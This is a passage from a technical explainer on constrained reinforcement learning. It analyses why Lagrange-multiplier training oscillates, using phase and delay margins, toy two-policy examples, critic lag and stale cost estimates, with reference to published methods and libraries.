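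In *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization*, Platt later implemented the equations in an electronic circuit that minimised a quadratic function of two variables under a linear constraint. Voltages represented the variables and the multiplier. The constraint depended on an external voltage that jumped back and forth between two levels, and at first the circuit followed the jumps closely. Platt then reduced the capacitance in the multiplier's part of the circuit, which makes the multiplier change faster, as raising α would. With the friction unchanged, the circuit now oscillated around the constraint before settling. The experiment confirms the effect of α in a physical system with no learning policy or sampled episodes. The circuit's objective and constraint had the same simple shapes as in the one-number model, so the experiment does not test the more complicated case of a neural network.

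### Overshoot as accumulated lag

Control engineers can also explain the overshoot by adding up the lags around the feedback loop. The integrator contributes a lag of 90° at every frequency. The policy adds further lag because it takes time to respond when λ changes. This extra lag is almost zero when λ swings slowly, but rises to nearly 90° when λ swings so quickly that it reverses before the policy has moved far. In the one-number model, the policy's lag at frequency ω is arctan(ω/(ηa)).

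A total lag of 180° would put the loop on the edge of instability. A prompt correction opposes the swing in cost that produced it, but if the correction arrives half a cycle late, the cost has already swung to the other side and the correction pushes it further out. The loop gain is the size of the returning swing relative to the original. At a lag of 180°, the swing shrinks with each trip around the loop if the gain is below 1, repeats forever if it is exactly 1, and grows if it is above 1.

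Engineers therefore look at the frequency at which the loop gain equals 1, and measure how far the lag there falls short of 180°. The difference is the phase margin. In the numerical model the loop gain is α/(ω√(ω² + 1)), which gives the following margins:

- At α = 1, the gain equals 1 at a frequency of 0.79. The policy's lag there is 38°, so the total is 128° and the phase margin is about 52°.
- At α = 25, the gain equals 1 at a frequency of 4.95. The policy's lag is 79°, so the total is 169° and the margin is about 11°.

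Raising α makes the loop respond to faster swings. The integrator still lags by 90°, but the policy lags more on faster swings, and this extra lag uses up the phase margin.

MIT's *Principles of Automatic Control Lecture 23* works through a loop of this form and gives the rule of thumb that the damping ratio is roughly the phase margin in degrees divided by 100. For the two cases above, the rule gives 0.52 and 0.11, close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.1. According to the notes, the phase margin predicts peak overshoot well even in systems that do not follow a simple spring equation. The phase margin would therefore be useful in real training, where nobody has a formula for the policy's response, if the lag can be measured.

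By the usual standards, α = 1 is reasonable and α = 25 is poor. The Toronto textbook describes margins of 45° to 65° as decent, and the policy that swung from a cost of 60 down to 6 has a margin of about 21°. MIT's notes also recommend that the gain fall in proportion to frequency near the frequency where the loop gain is 1. In the numerical model, the gain falls that way only at frequencies below about 1 and much faster above it, so following this recommendation limits α to about 1.4.

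The model's total lag approaches 180° as α rises but never reaches it, so its oscillations die out at any multiplier step size. Centorrino and colleagues prove more generally that, for a smooth, strongly convex loss with linear equality constraints, continuous-time training converges exponentially at every positive integral gain. Their guarantee doesn't cover delays, and the model's margin is only 11°, so even a short delay in measuring the cost could keep the oscillations going.

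## When do the swings never die out?

In the one-number model, friction from the curvature a eventually stops every oscillation. The swings never die out if there is no curvature, and noise or a multiplier that overcorrects can also keep them going. Researchers often call all of the following patterns oscillation, although they have different causes.

| Pattern in the training log | Size of the swings | Test |
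|---|---|---|
| Decaying oscillation | Each peak is smaller than the last | Train for longer, and the swings disappear |
| Neutral orbit | Constant, but depends on the starting point | Change λ by hand, and the swings keep their new size |
| Limit cycle | Constant, and the same from different starting points | Change λ by hand, and the swings return to their old size |
| Noise-driven oscillation | Irregular | Use larger batches, and the swings shrink |

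Slowly decaying swings can look constant in a short log. *Clb3-centered regulations are recurrent across distinct parameter regions*, which models the cell cycle in yeast, required five peaks within 5% of the highest one in the last part of a simulation. The same check would work on a training log if the noise is small.

Noise can sustain an oscillation that would otherwise die out. *Beyond diagonal noise* describes the standard example from ecology, in which random births and deaths keep predator and prey numbers oscillating even though the noise-free model settles. Noisy cost estimates can also sustain oscillations in training. In the earlier example, the policy starts at a cost of 60. If each batch misses the true cost by a random error with a standard deviation of 10, then by calculation the true cost keeps swinging around 25 with a standard deviation of about 4, in cycles of roughly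 48 rounds. Batches with four times as many episodes would halve both the error and the swings.

A limit cycle with added noise looks irregular, like a noise-driven oscillation, but its timing is steadier. *Emergent Oscillations in Networks of Stochastic Spiking Neurons* distinguishes the two by comparing a signal with a delayed copy of itself. After a delay of several cycles, the copy still matches well for a limit cycle but much less well for a noise-driven oscillation.

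### A problem with no friction

Constrained decision problems can lack friction because of how reward and cost add up. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state. Number the state-action pairs, and let qᵢ be the average number of times per episode that pair i occurs. If pair i earns reward rᵢ and costs cᵢ, then

J_R = Σ rᵢqᵢ and J_C = Σ cᵢqᵢ

L = Σ (rᵢ − λcᵢ) qᵢ + λd

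For a fixed λ, L is linear in q, because a robot that spends twice as many steps in a hazard pays exactly twice the cost. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, start from this form to explain why constrained training may never settle. A linear function has no curvature, so Platt and Barr's damping matrix is zero when q is the variable. In the one-number model, setting a to zero leaves

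x″ + ηαc² (x − x*) = 0

The system behaves like a frictionless mass on a spring. The quantity (x − x*)²/η + (λ − λ*)²/α never changes, so x and λ circle the solution forever, at a distance that depends on where they started.

Because training moves in rounds, the order of the updates also matters. If the policy trains with the λ just computed in the same round, the orbit neither shrinks nor grows over time, as long as the step sizes are not too large. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that such orbits stay bounded and keep returning close to their starting point. If both updates use the previous round's values, the swings grow by a factor of √(1 + ηαc²) per round. Moskovitz and colleagues show this outward spiral for the function xy, where one player changes x to lower it and the other changes y to raise it.

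Practical algorithms adjust network parameters θ rather than q, and reward and cost curve as θ changes. But that curvature need not damp the swings. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies problems that are linear except that each player's parameters first pass through a nonlinear function. From suitable starting points, the parameters still keep swinging, like a frictionless pendulum. With a single policy parameter, the curvature slows the motion in some parts of the cycle and speeds it up in others, and the two effects cancel.

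### Two policies and a limit between them

Suppose training can produce only two policies. The risky policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, and the safe policy has a reward of 4 and a cost of 10. The cost limit is 25. At a given λ, the risky policy scores 10 − 40λ and the safe one scores 4 − 10λ, so the safe policy scores higher once λ exceeds 0.2. Assume that training switches immediately to the policy with the higher score, and that α = 0.01.

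| Round | λ | Better policy | Cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Risky | 40 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Safe | 10 | −15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | Risky | 40 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Safe | 10 | −15 |

The pattern repeats forever. The average cost is exactly 25, but the risky policy exceeds the limit and the safe policy earns less reward than the limit allows. A smaller α doesn't shrink the jumps in cost. At α = 0.001, λ moves by only 0.015 a round, but the cost still jumps between 40 and 10 each time λ crosses 0.2.

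The best solution is to use each policy in half of the episodes, chosen at random, which gives an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 7. Using the risky policy more often would exceed the cost limit, and using it less often would lower the reward.

No fixed λ makes training choose this mixture. If p is the share of risky episodes, the mixture scores

4 + 6p − λ(10 + 30p) = 4 − 10λ + (6 − 30λ)p

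This is a straight line in p. It slopes upwards when λ is below 0.2, so the best choice is p = 1, and downwards when λ is above 0.2, so the best choice is p = 0. At exactly 0.2 the line is flat and every mixture scores 2, so the half-and-half mixture ties with the risky policy that breaks the limit. An integral controller has no resting point with this plant, because it can hold λ still only when the violation is zero, and no value of λ reliably produces a cost of 25.

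Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that knowing λ* reduces a constrained problem to an ordinary one. A constrained Markov decision process may need a policy that chooses actions at random, whereas an ordinary one always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state.

The cost limit determines how often the two policies alternate. With a limit of 20, the risky policy exceeds it by 20 and the safe policy is 10 below it, so there are two safe rounds for every risky one. With a limit of 11, only about one round in 30 is risky. With a limit of 10, the safe policy never lowers λ, so the switching stops once λ passes 0.2. With a limit of 40, λ can only fall, and training stays with the risky policy.

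Moskovitz and colleagues make the same argument for costs between 0 and some maximum. If the limit is 0, the multiplier can only rise, and avoiding cost eventually dominates. If the limit is the maximum, the multiplier falls to zero and reward dominates. They call the argument relatively informal, and it is exact only at those two limits, since a limit of 11 in the example still allows an occasional risky round. They also found that earlier researchers had chosen extreme limits for tasks in the Real-World RL Suite, a common benchmark, to avoid oscillations. Smooth training curves on those tasks are therefore weak evidence that training would settle at an intermediate limit.

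### A good average and a bad final policy

λ is a running sum of violations, so the average violation shrinks towards zero as long as λ stays within a fixed range. The average cost therefore approaches the limit, even if every policy is far from it.

Average-iterate convergence means that the average of all the policies and multipliers so far approaches a solution, while last-iterate convergence means that the latest policy and multiplier do. Standard results from game theory establish average-iterate convergence for many constrained problems, but not last-iterate convergence. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that guarantees about averages can hide policies that oscillate or overshoot.

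A good average is hard to turn into a policy that a robot can use. Averaging the occupancy measures gives a valid policy whose reward and cost are the averages of the originals, but averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't, because a network's behaviour is not linear in its weights. Moskovitz and colleagues tested both on a problem with two states, where the agent earned reward for one action but could take it at most half the time. The policy oscillated when they stored it as a table, but its average approached the solution. The average failed to converge when they used a neural network and averaged its weights.

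Another option is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit then holds only on average over the random choice. In the two-policy example, if a factory picked one policy at random for each robot, half of its robots would break the limit in the long run.

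Averaging over training runs can hide the swings too. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The average over several runs looked stable, but in a single run the figure switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward. Runs peak at different times, so their swings partly cancel in the average.

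In another of their tests, an agent moved a paddle to catch falling balls but could spend only a short time on the left of the screen. Under the ordinary Lagrangian method, it either caught the balls on the left and stayed there too long, or ignored them. Under their method, it learned to wait on the right until the last moment, so it caught the ball and stayed within the limit.

### How growing swings reach a fixed size

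Swings that grow each round must eventually reach a boundary. Suppose the policy in the two-policy example changes gradually, with p moving by η(6 − 30λ) each round, and both updates use the previous round's values. With η = 0.02 and α = 0.0005, a small swing of 3 above and below the limit grows by about a third in each 66-round cycle.

In the sixth cycle, the swing would pass 15, but p cannot go above 1 or below 0. The cost therefore stays at 40 until λ has risen past 0.2, then begins to fall. Every later cycle leaves this boundary from nearly the same point and follows nearly the same path. If training starts with a much larger λ, the cost first stays at 10 instead, then joins the same cycle. The limits on p thus turn a growing oscillation into a limit cycle between costs of 10 and 40.

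The floor on λ can also keep the swings going indefinitely, though they are smaller. With η and α both at 0.002, λ reaches zero before p reaches either end of its range. λ stays at zero until the cost has climbed back to 25, so every cycle starts with the cost at 25 and λ at zero. The cost swings between about 18 and 31 for as long as training lasts.

Many algorithms also cap how far the policy can move in one round. In this model, the cap slows the growth of the swings but doesn't stop it. Once λ is far from 0.2, the policy moves by the capped amount however large λ becomes, so each half-cycle widens the swing by about one capped step instead of by a fixed percentage. The floor or the ends of the range for p then set the swing's final size.

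### Why training often settles

If the reward curves downwards enough, as in the earlier policy with a cost of 60, small steps lead to convergence. With that policy's step size of 0.5, and ignoring the floor, the swings die out if α is below 7.8 when the policy uses the newly updated λ, or below 0.1 when both updates use old values. The earlier example used an α of 0.035, which is below both limits.

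Training can settle even on a problem without curvature if a suitable policy exists. If the two-policy example also had a careful policy, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 25, λ would be 0.25 after the first round. At that value the careful policy scores 1.75, the safe one 1.5 and the risky one 0, so training switches to the careful policy. Its cost equals the limit, so the violation is zero and λ stops changing. If its cost were slightly above or below 25, λ would keep changing. But if many policies have similar costs, training can switch between them with only small swings. Robots that can vary their speed continuously have many such policies, which probably helps to explain why constrained training often settles.

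Training may not find a suitable policy even when one exists. In the walking task, Moskovitz and colleagues' method learned a kneeling walk that kept the figure below the height limit. The ordinary method usually ended with the figure lying down or walking upright.

A common way to add curvature is entropy regularisation, which gives the policy a bonus for choosing at random. The bonus is a strength τ times the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. In the two-policy example, the best share of risky episodes becomes

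p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6 − 30λ)/τ))

At λ = 0.2 this gives exactly one half, and no other mixture ties with it. Whether λ settles there still depends on the step size. With τ = 1 and α = 0.001, once λ is near 0.2, each round removes about 22% of its remaining error. With α = 0.01, the multiplier overcorrects, and the cost eventually alternates between about 17 and 33.

Lu and colleagues combined entropy regularisation with a small term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. They tested the method on a choice between two actions, where the best policy takes the first 30% of the time and the second 70%. Their method converged, while an earlier one without these additions kept oscillating. They also proved that the final policy converges in larger problems, but the guaranteed rate is slow enough that halving the permitted error can take about 11 times as many policy updates.

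Moskovitz and colleagues add damping differently. Their method, ReLOAD, uses optimistic gradients, an existing technique that replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The multiplier update then adds α(2eₖ − eₖ₋₁) instead of αeₖ. The extra term, α(eₖ − eₖ₋₁), sums over all rounds to α times the latest violation plus a constant, which gives the multiplier a proportional term.

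They prove that using optimism for only the policy or only the multiplier is not always enough, and suggest that this may be why the PID method of Stooke and colleagues has no guarantee of last-iterate convergence. In the frictionless one-number model, whether an optimistic multiplier alone is enough depends on the order of the updates. If both updates use old values, the swings still grow very slightly. If the policy uses the newly updated λ, the swings die out for small step sizes.

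### Switching on purpose

If the best behaviour is a mixture of policies, a robot can also produce it by switching between them after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that does this. In the main example, an agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each, and should otherwise spend as much time as possible in a third region, R₀, between them.

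A policy that chooses at random between staying and moving on solves the task, but no fixed pair of multipliers makes it the only best policy. λ₁ and λ₂ act as rewards for being in R₁ and R₂, and the reward for R₀ is 1. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ whenever it can. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in R₁ forever. If both equal 1, all policies are equally good.

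Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input, alongside the state. The method has two stages:

1. In training, the agent practises with many different values of the multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each. The multipliers do not follow the violations at this stage.
2. In use, the ordinary update changes the multipliers according to how much time the agent has spent in each region. If the agent has neglected R₁, λ₁ rises until the agent goes there and stays.

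The integral controller therefore keeps running after training, and its sum records which requirements the agent has fallen behind on. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent meets every requirement with probability one. Its average reward is at most αB²/2 below the best possible, where B is the most that any single step can differ from a requirement. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement with some margin and that the measurements are unbiased.

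In their simulation, the agent switched between always leaving R₁ and always staying in it. Neither behaviour alone solves the task, but over time the agent spent a third of its steps in R₁. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

The method suits limits on a long-run total, such as wear on a robot's joints. In the two-policy example, it would alternate risky and safe episodes, so it would fail if every episode had to stay below 25. For that stricter goal, Sootla and colleagues also extended the state, but with a running record of the cost. Their method imposes an infinite penalty as soon as the agent breaks the constraint, as *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) explains.

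Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran ordinary Lagrangian training on the monitoring task. The policy switched between the same two behaviours, but much more slowly, because it had to relearn each one. In one case λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 short training runs, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. Meanwhile λ₁ kept rising, and the agent fell further behind on its time in R₁.

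## How do slow policy learning and late cost estimates make it worse?

The policy's slow switch in the monitoring task is one example of a delay in the feedback loop. Whatever causes the delay, λ is well past the required value by the time the measured cost reflects a correction.

### Two policies with a three-round delay

In the earlier two-policy example, training switched policies as soon as λ crossed 0.2, so the cost alternated every round between 40 under the risky policy and 10 under the safe one, on either side of the limit of 25. If training instead responds to the value λ had three rounds earlier, with α still at 0.01, the calculation settles into a cycle of 12 rounds.

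| Rounds | Policy | λ in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Risky | 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 |
| 6–12 | Safe | 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0, 0 |

λ passes 0.2 in round 3, but the risky policy stays in place until round 6. By then λ is 0.75, almost four times the switching value. It drops below 0.2 again in round 10, and the risky policy returns three rounds later, at the start of the next cycle.

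The delay turns single unsafe rounds into runs of five. The average cost is still only 22.5, because λ is already at its floor in the last two safe rounds. Each of those rounds has a violation of −15 that cannot lower λ any further. Together they total −30 every 12 rounds, which puts the average cost 2.5 below the limit. Without the floor, runs of seven risky rounds would alternate with runs of seven safe ones, and the average cost would be exactly 25. This training run is therefore over-conservative on average, and its average reward is 6.5, compared with 7 for the best mixture of the two policies.

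A smaller α does not shorten the unsafe runs. At α = 0.001, λ stays between about 0.15 and 0.26 and never reaches its floor, but the cost is still 40 for seven rounds and then 10 for seven.

### Slow responses inside the policy

Real training has both a slow policy response and a delay, and they affect the loop differently. A slow policy starts to move as soon as λ changes, but takes many rounds to finish. In the one-number model, it covers 63% of the distance in 1/(ηa) rounds, which is 20 rounds for the policy that starts at a cost of 60. This slowness never adds more than 90° of phase lag. With a pure delay, nothing happens until the delay is over. A delay of τ shifts a swing of frequency ω by ωτ radians, so the phase lag keeps growing as the swings get faster.

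Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is designed to keep policy changes small. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, and Stooke and colleagues set that fraction at 10%. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut through a hazard half the time. At 10% a round, it needs about 22 rounds to get down to taking the shortcut 5% of the time, even if λ is already high enough to make the shortcut a bad choice.

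*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) bounds how slowly a policy can respond when a table stores its action probabilities and an entropy bonus smooths its choices. With λ fixed and a discount factor of 0.99, the upper bound on the error from stopping the policy's training early shrinks by 1% with each full-sized update, so halving it takes 69 updates. Actual training may be faster, but few implementations keep λ fixed for that long.

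The cost critic also adds lag, because it learns from what earlier policies did. After the policy changes, the critic's predictions still partly describe the old behaviour. Convergence proofs typically avoid this problem by having the critics learn faster than the policy, and the policy learn faster than the multiplier, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

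Some algorithms slow the critic down deliberately. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains its critics using predictions from a target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly to keep learning stable. In the simpler of two environments that Roy and colleagues used, the copy moved 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update, which puts it about 199 updates behind. The critics updated every 200 time steps and λ every 2,000, so the copy trailed by roughly 20 updates of λ. The copy supplies only the predicted later costs, while the immediate cost of an action comes from stored experience. A critic can therefore correct its prediction sooner for a hazard one step ahead than for one many steps away.

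A critic can also become outdated when λ changes, even if the policy stays the same. Some earlier methods trained a single critic on the reward minus λ times the cost. Suppose that, from a certain state, the policy will earn 12 more units of reward and incur 4 more units of cost. The critic should predict 8 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 3. If λ rises from 1 to 3, the critic still predicts 8 until further training corrects it, and meanwhile the policy learns partly from the old penalty. This resembles the three-round delay in the two-policy example.

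With separate critics, the program can compute 12 − 3 × 4 using the new λ. Stooke and colleagues keep two critics for this reason, and Roy and colleagues use one for each requirement and one for the main task. The PPO code in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also estimates reward and cost separately and combines them using the current λ. Separate critics remove only the delay caused by changes in λ, because both critics still need time to adjust when the policy changes.

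### Which cost estimate changes λ?

Critic lag affects the policy in any algorithm that trains the policy on the critic's predictions. It affects λ directly only if the multiplier update also uses the critic to estimate J_C.

OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code reads the average episode cost from the training log and passes it to the multiplier update. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documentation describes the same approach, with an update every epoch based on the cost of the current episodes. Errors in the critic's cost estimates don't directly affect the multiplier in either library, because the update uses costs that the robot actually incurred.

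An algorithm that learns from stored experience can also update λ from measured episode costs. OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian code uses the cost critic in the policy's loss but updates λ from logged episode costs. Similarly, in their version of SAC, Yu and colleagues train the policy and critics on stored data and update λ using costs from recent episodes.

Methods that limit cost in every state, rather than on average, often cannot rely on episode totals. They need a multiplier for each state, so they train a neural network to map states to multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual update for such a network. The update uses the cost critic to predict the violation from each state in a sample, then raises or lowers the multipliers accordingly. A critic that lags therefore misdirects both the policy and the multipliers.

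The network also spreads errors between states. Raising the multiplier for a state near a hazard tends to raise it for similar states that are safe, so a late correction can make the policy over-conservative in those states. If the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, new training data may contain few examples from it, and the network may forget the penalty that kept the policy away. The paper's proposed remedy includes a quadratic penalty, which responds to the present violation and so partly makes up for late multipliers.

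*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes training with a multiplier as highly susceptible to errors in the estimated cumulative cost. A constant error changes the cost at which training settles. A delay leaves that cost unchanged, because old and new measurements agree once the policy stops changing. Before then, however, the delay weakens the damping that would let the policy settle.

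### How old is a measured cost?

Cost estimates from real episodes can also be out of date. For slow oscillations, the delay this adds is close to the average age of the data behind the estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Average age |
|---|---|
| Whole episodes run by the current policy | 0 rounds |
| Episodes of 1,000 steps, collected 128 steps per round | About 4 rounds |
| Moving average of the last N rounds | (N − 1)/2 rounds |
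| Exponential average with a weight of 0.95 on the past | 19 rounds |
| Random sample from a full store of 1,000,000 time steps | About 500,000 time steps |

The second row follows from the settings of Stooke and colleagues, who ran 104 copies of a task in parallel and collected 128 time steps from each copy in every round. An episode therefore lasted about eight rounds, and the policy changed after each round. When the episode ended, its total cost included steps taken by all of those policies, and the average step was 500 time steps old, or about four rounds. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30 whole episodes, which avoids this delay but changes λ less often per time step.

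A moving average over N rounds gives equal weight to measurements 0 to N − 1 rounds old, so their average age is (N − 1)/2 rounds. Averaging the last ten rounds delays the signal by 4.5 rounds.

An exponential average updates a running value instead of storing a list. With a weight of w on the past, the rule is

new average = w × old average + (1 − w) × latest cost

A measurement from j rounds ago has weight (1 − w)wʲ. The average age under these weights is w/(1 − w) rounds, which is 19 at w = 0.95 and 9 at w = 0.9.

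The filter delays fast swings by fewer rounds, but it also shrinks them. The policy that starts at a cost of 60 oscillates in cycles of about 48 rounds. By calculation, an exponential average with w = 0.95 delays a swing of that length by about 9 rounds and reduces its size to 37%. The delay amounts to 65° of phase lag, about three times the loop's phase margin of about 21°.

It therefore matters which terms of the controller receive the smoothed cost. Stooke and colleagues used a smoothing weight of 0.95 for the proportional term and 0.9 for the derivative term, but gave the integral term the unsmoothed cost. OmniSafe's PID code has the same structure. This makes sense because the integral term already lags by 90° and its running sum evens out some of the noise, so smoothing its input would mostly add delay.

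Smoothing also weakens the proportional and derivative terms. The proportional term helps because it moves in step with the violation, 90° ahead of the integral term. In a 48-round cycle, smoothing with a weight of 0.95 would remove 65° of that lead. The derivative term compares the smoothed cost with its value 15 rounds earlier, so it measures the trend at the middle of that interval, 7.5 rounds ago. Smoothing adds another 9 rounds of delay, so the controller responds to a trend that is about 16 rounds old.

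These delays probably did little harm in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. Their runs of 40 million time steps contained about 3,000 rounds, and a delay of 19 rounds is short compared with a cycle that lasts several hundred. The same weight would be a poor choice for a run in which the cost rises and falls every 50 rounds.

### Stored data from old policies

Roy and colleagues had to decide how often to update the multipliers when they combined SAC with a Lagrangian method. SAC keeps past time steps in a replay buffer and trains the policy and critics on random samples from it. In their simpler environment, the buffer held a million steps, so a sample from the full buffer was 500,000 steps old on average, and the multipliers had been updated 250 times since it was collected.

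Old data is less of a problem for the policy than those numbers suggest. When SAC trains a critic on an old time step, it predicts future value using a next action chosen by the current policy. The critic can therefore learn about the current policy from an old step, although the old data may contain little information about the states that policy now visits. A plain average of the costs in the buffer has no such correction, so it measures how safe the robot was in the past.

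Roy and colleagues considered three ways to update the multipliers:

- SAC normally updates after every time step. If the multipliers also did so using only fresh data, each update would rely on a single step, which is a very noisy estimate of the cost.
- They could freeze the policy while collecting a full batch for the multipliers. The estimate would be fresh and less noisy, but the policy would learn much less from the same number of steps.
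- They could update the multipliers very frequently from a large set of samples, many of which came from earlier policies. In preliminary experiments, this led to "significant overshoot" and made it harder for the multipliers to settle.

The compromise in the simpler environment was to update the policy every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000, using only data from the latest 2,000 steps. Each batch came from ten successive versions of the policy, so its data was on average 4.5 policy updates old.

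The control account predicts this overshoot, but the overshoot is weak evidence that delay was the cause. Roy and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary experiments, and the problematic method combined old data with frequent updates. Updating a multiplier ten times as often with the same step size has about the same effect as making α ten times larger, which can cause overshoot even without delay.

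In the larger environment, the multipliers were updated after every time step, each time using the latest 5,000 steps. That data was about 2,500 steps old on average, in a run of up to 50 million steps. The multiplier step size was 600 times smaller than in the simpler environment. The trained agent completed the task and respected all four constraints, so training can succeed with frequent updates if each one is small and uses recent data.

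### The price of one stale round

Updating the policy and λ in the wrong order is enough to create a delay. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code first updates λ using the cost of the latest episodes, then trains the policy with the new λ. Its SAC-Lagrangian code first trains the policy with the old λ, then updates λ using episodes run before the policy changed, so both updates use values that are one step out of date.

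The one-number model gives the exact effect. Let x and λ now stand for the distances from their resting values, and treat each round as a single step of each update. If the policy uses the new λ, one round gives

new λ = λ + αcx

new x = (1 − ηa − ηαc²) x − ηcλ

If both updates use old values, the equation for λ stays the same, but the policy becomes

new x = (1 − ηa) x − ηcλ

In both cases, each round multiplies the pair (x, λ) by the same 2 × 2 matrix. When the system oscillates, the determinant of that matrix is the square of the factor by which the swings grow or shrink in a round. The determinants are

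fresh order: (1 − ηa − ηαc²) + ηαc² = 1 − ηa

stale order: 1 − ηa + ηαc²

With η = 0.1, a = c = 1 and α = 2, the determinant is 0.9 in the fresh order, so the swings shrink by about 5% a round. In the stale order it is 1.1, so they grow by about 5% a round. Both systems oscillate in cycles of about 14 rounds, so over each cycle the swings roughly halve in the fresh order and roughly double in the stale one, with the same step sizes and policy.

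In the stale order, the swings grow whenever α is larger than a/c². The policy step size η does not appear in that condition, so reducing only η slows the growth but does not stop it.

The calculation probably overstates the difference between the two OmniSafe algorithms. SAC makes many small policy updates, and a step based on a stale cost estimate does little harm if λ and the policy move very little between measurements.

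A one-round delay is also less dangerous if λ is not a running sum. Yu and colleagues replace gradient ascent with a rule that calculates λ afresh from each batch of episodes. The policy uses this value in the next round, so the rule always has a one-round delay. Suppose that changing λ by one unit changes the fully trained policy by at most b units, and that changing the policy by one unit changes the calculated λ by at most L units. Each trip around the loop then multiplies an error by at most q = bL.

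Yu and colleagues prove that training converges if q is below 1 and the errors in the estimates and policy updates vanish over time. The proof covers policies stored as a table and trained with an entropy bonus. The stale step cannot prevent this convergence, but it does slow it. An error takes two rounds to get around the loop, so the guaranteed reduction per round is a factor of √q instead of q. At q = 0.81, the error shrinks by at least 10% a round, compared with 19% if λ always used the newest policy.

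Gradient ascent on λ has no comparable limit L, since even a tiny violation will move λ arbitrarily far if it lasts long enough. The drawback of the rule proposed by Yu and colleagues is that, like a proportional controller, it can settle with the cost above its limit. Ruling this out requires matching one of the rule's settings to the best multiplier λ*, which nobody knows before training.

### How much delay can the loop absorb?

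The delay margin is the extra delay a stable loop can take before its oscillations stop dying out. It follows from the phase margin, which is the extra lag the loop can take before its total lag reaches 180°. A delay of τ adds ωτ radians of lag at angular frequency ω, so the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the angular frequency at which the loop gain is 1.

In the continuous model with η = a = c = 1, this gives a delay margin of about 1.15 time units at α = 1 and about 0.04 at α = 25. One time unit is the time the policy takes to complete 63% of its response to λ. At α = 25, a delay of about 4% of that time is therefore enough to sustain the oscillations. Without delay, they die out at every α.

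A larger α reduces the delay margin by lowering the phase margin and by speeding up the swings, so that the same delay takes up more of each cycle. If the damping ratio is well below 1, the delay margin is roughly a/(αc²). With time measured in rounds, the margin equals one round when α = a/c², which is also the step size at which a one-round delay stops the swings from dying out.

The delay margin is about 2.9 rounds for the policy that starts at a cost of 60, with α = 0.035. The next table gives the calculated size of a swing after one full cycle, ignoring the floor on λ.

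| Extra delay in rounds | Swing after one cycle, as a share of its earlier size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 103% |

With a delay of two rounds, the policy still settles, but so slowly that the swings could look permanent in a short training log. With a delay of three rounds, the swings grow by about 3% per cycle until λ reaches its floor. Lowering α to 0.01 raises the delay margin to about 11 rounds, but the cost then takes longer to fall to its limit.

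Collecting episodes 128 steps at a time causes a four-round delay, which would be too long for this invented policy at α = 0.035. The same delay may have been harmless for Stooke and colleagues' robots. Their delay margin depends on how their policies responded to λ, which is unknown.

### Comparing algorithms that use fresh and stored data

If old data were the main cause of the swings, algorithms that learn from a replay buffer should exceed the cost limit more often than those that use only fresh episodes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report results that allow a rough comparison. They trained four algorithms with the ordinary multiplier update on two robot tasks and measured how often the cost exceeded the limit during training.

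| Algorithm | Training data | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fresh | 68% | 81% |
| TRPO | Fresh | 55% | 64% |
| DDPG | Stored | 66% | 71% |
| TD3 | Stored | 81% | 75% |

TRPO, an older algorithm related to PPO that limits each policy change more strictly, had the lowest rate on both tasks. Like TRPO, PPO uses fresh data, but it had the highest rate on RacecarGoal and a slightly higher rate than DDPG on CarPush. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of about 19 percentage points for PPO on each task.

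The comparison does not rule out an effect of delay, because the four algorithms differ in their policy steps, exploration and use of critics as well as in the age of their data. A high violation rate can also occur without oscillation, since a policy whose cost stays slightly above the limit throughout training violates it 100% of the time.

A direct test would keep the algorithm, the task and α the same, and update the multiplier using the cost measured one, two, five or ten rounds earlier. If the control account is right, the swings should die out more slowly as the delay increases, and beyond some delay they should stop dying out. That delay should be shorter when α is larger. Neither the preliminary experiments of Roy and colleagues nor the comparison of the four algorithms varies the delay on its own.

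## Should the multiplier learn slowly or quickly?

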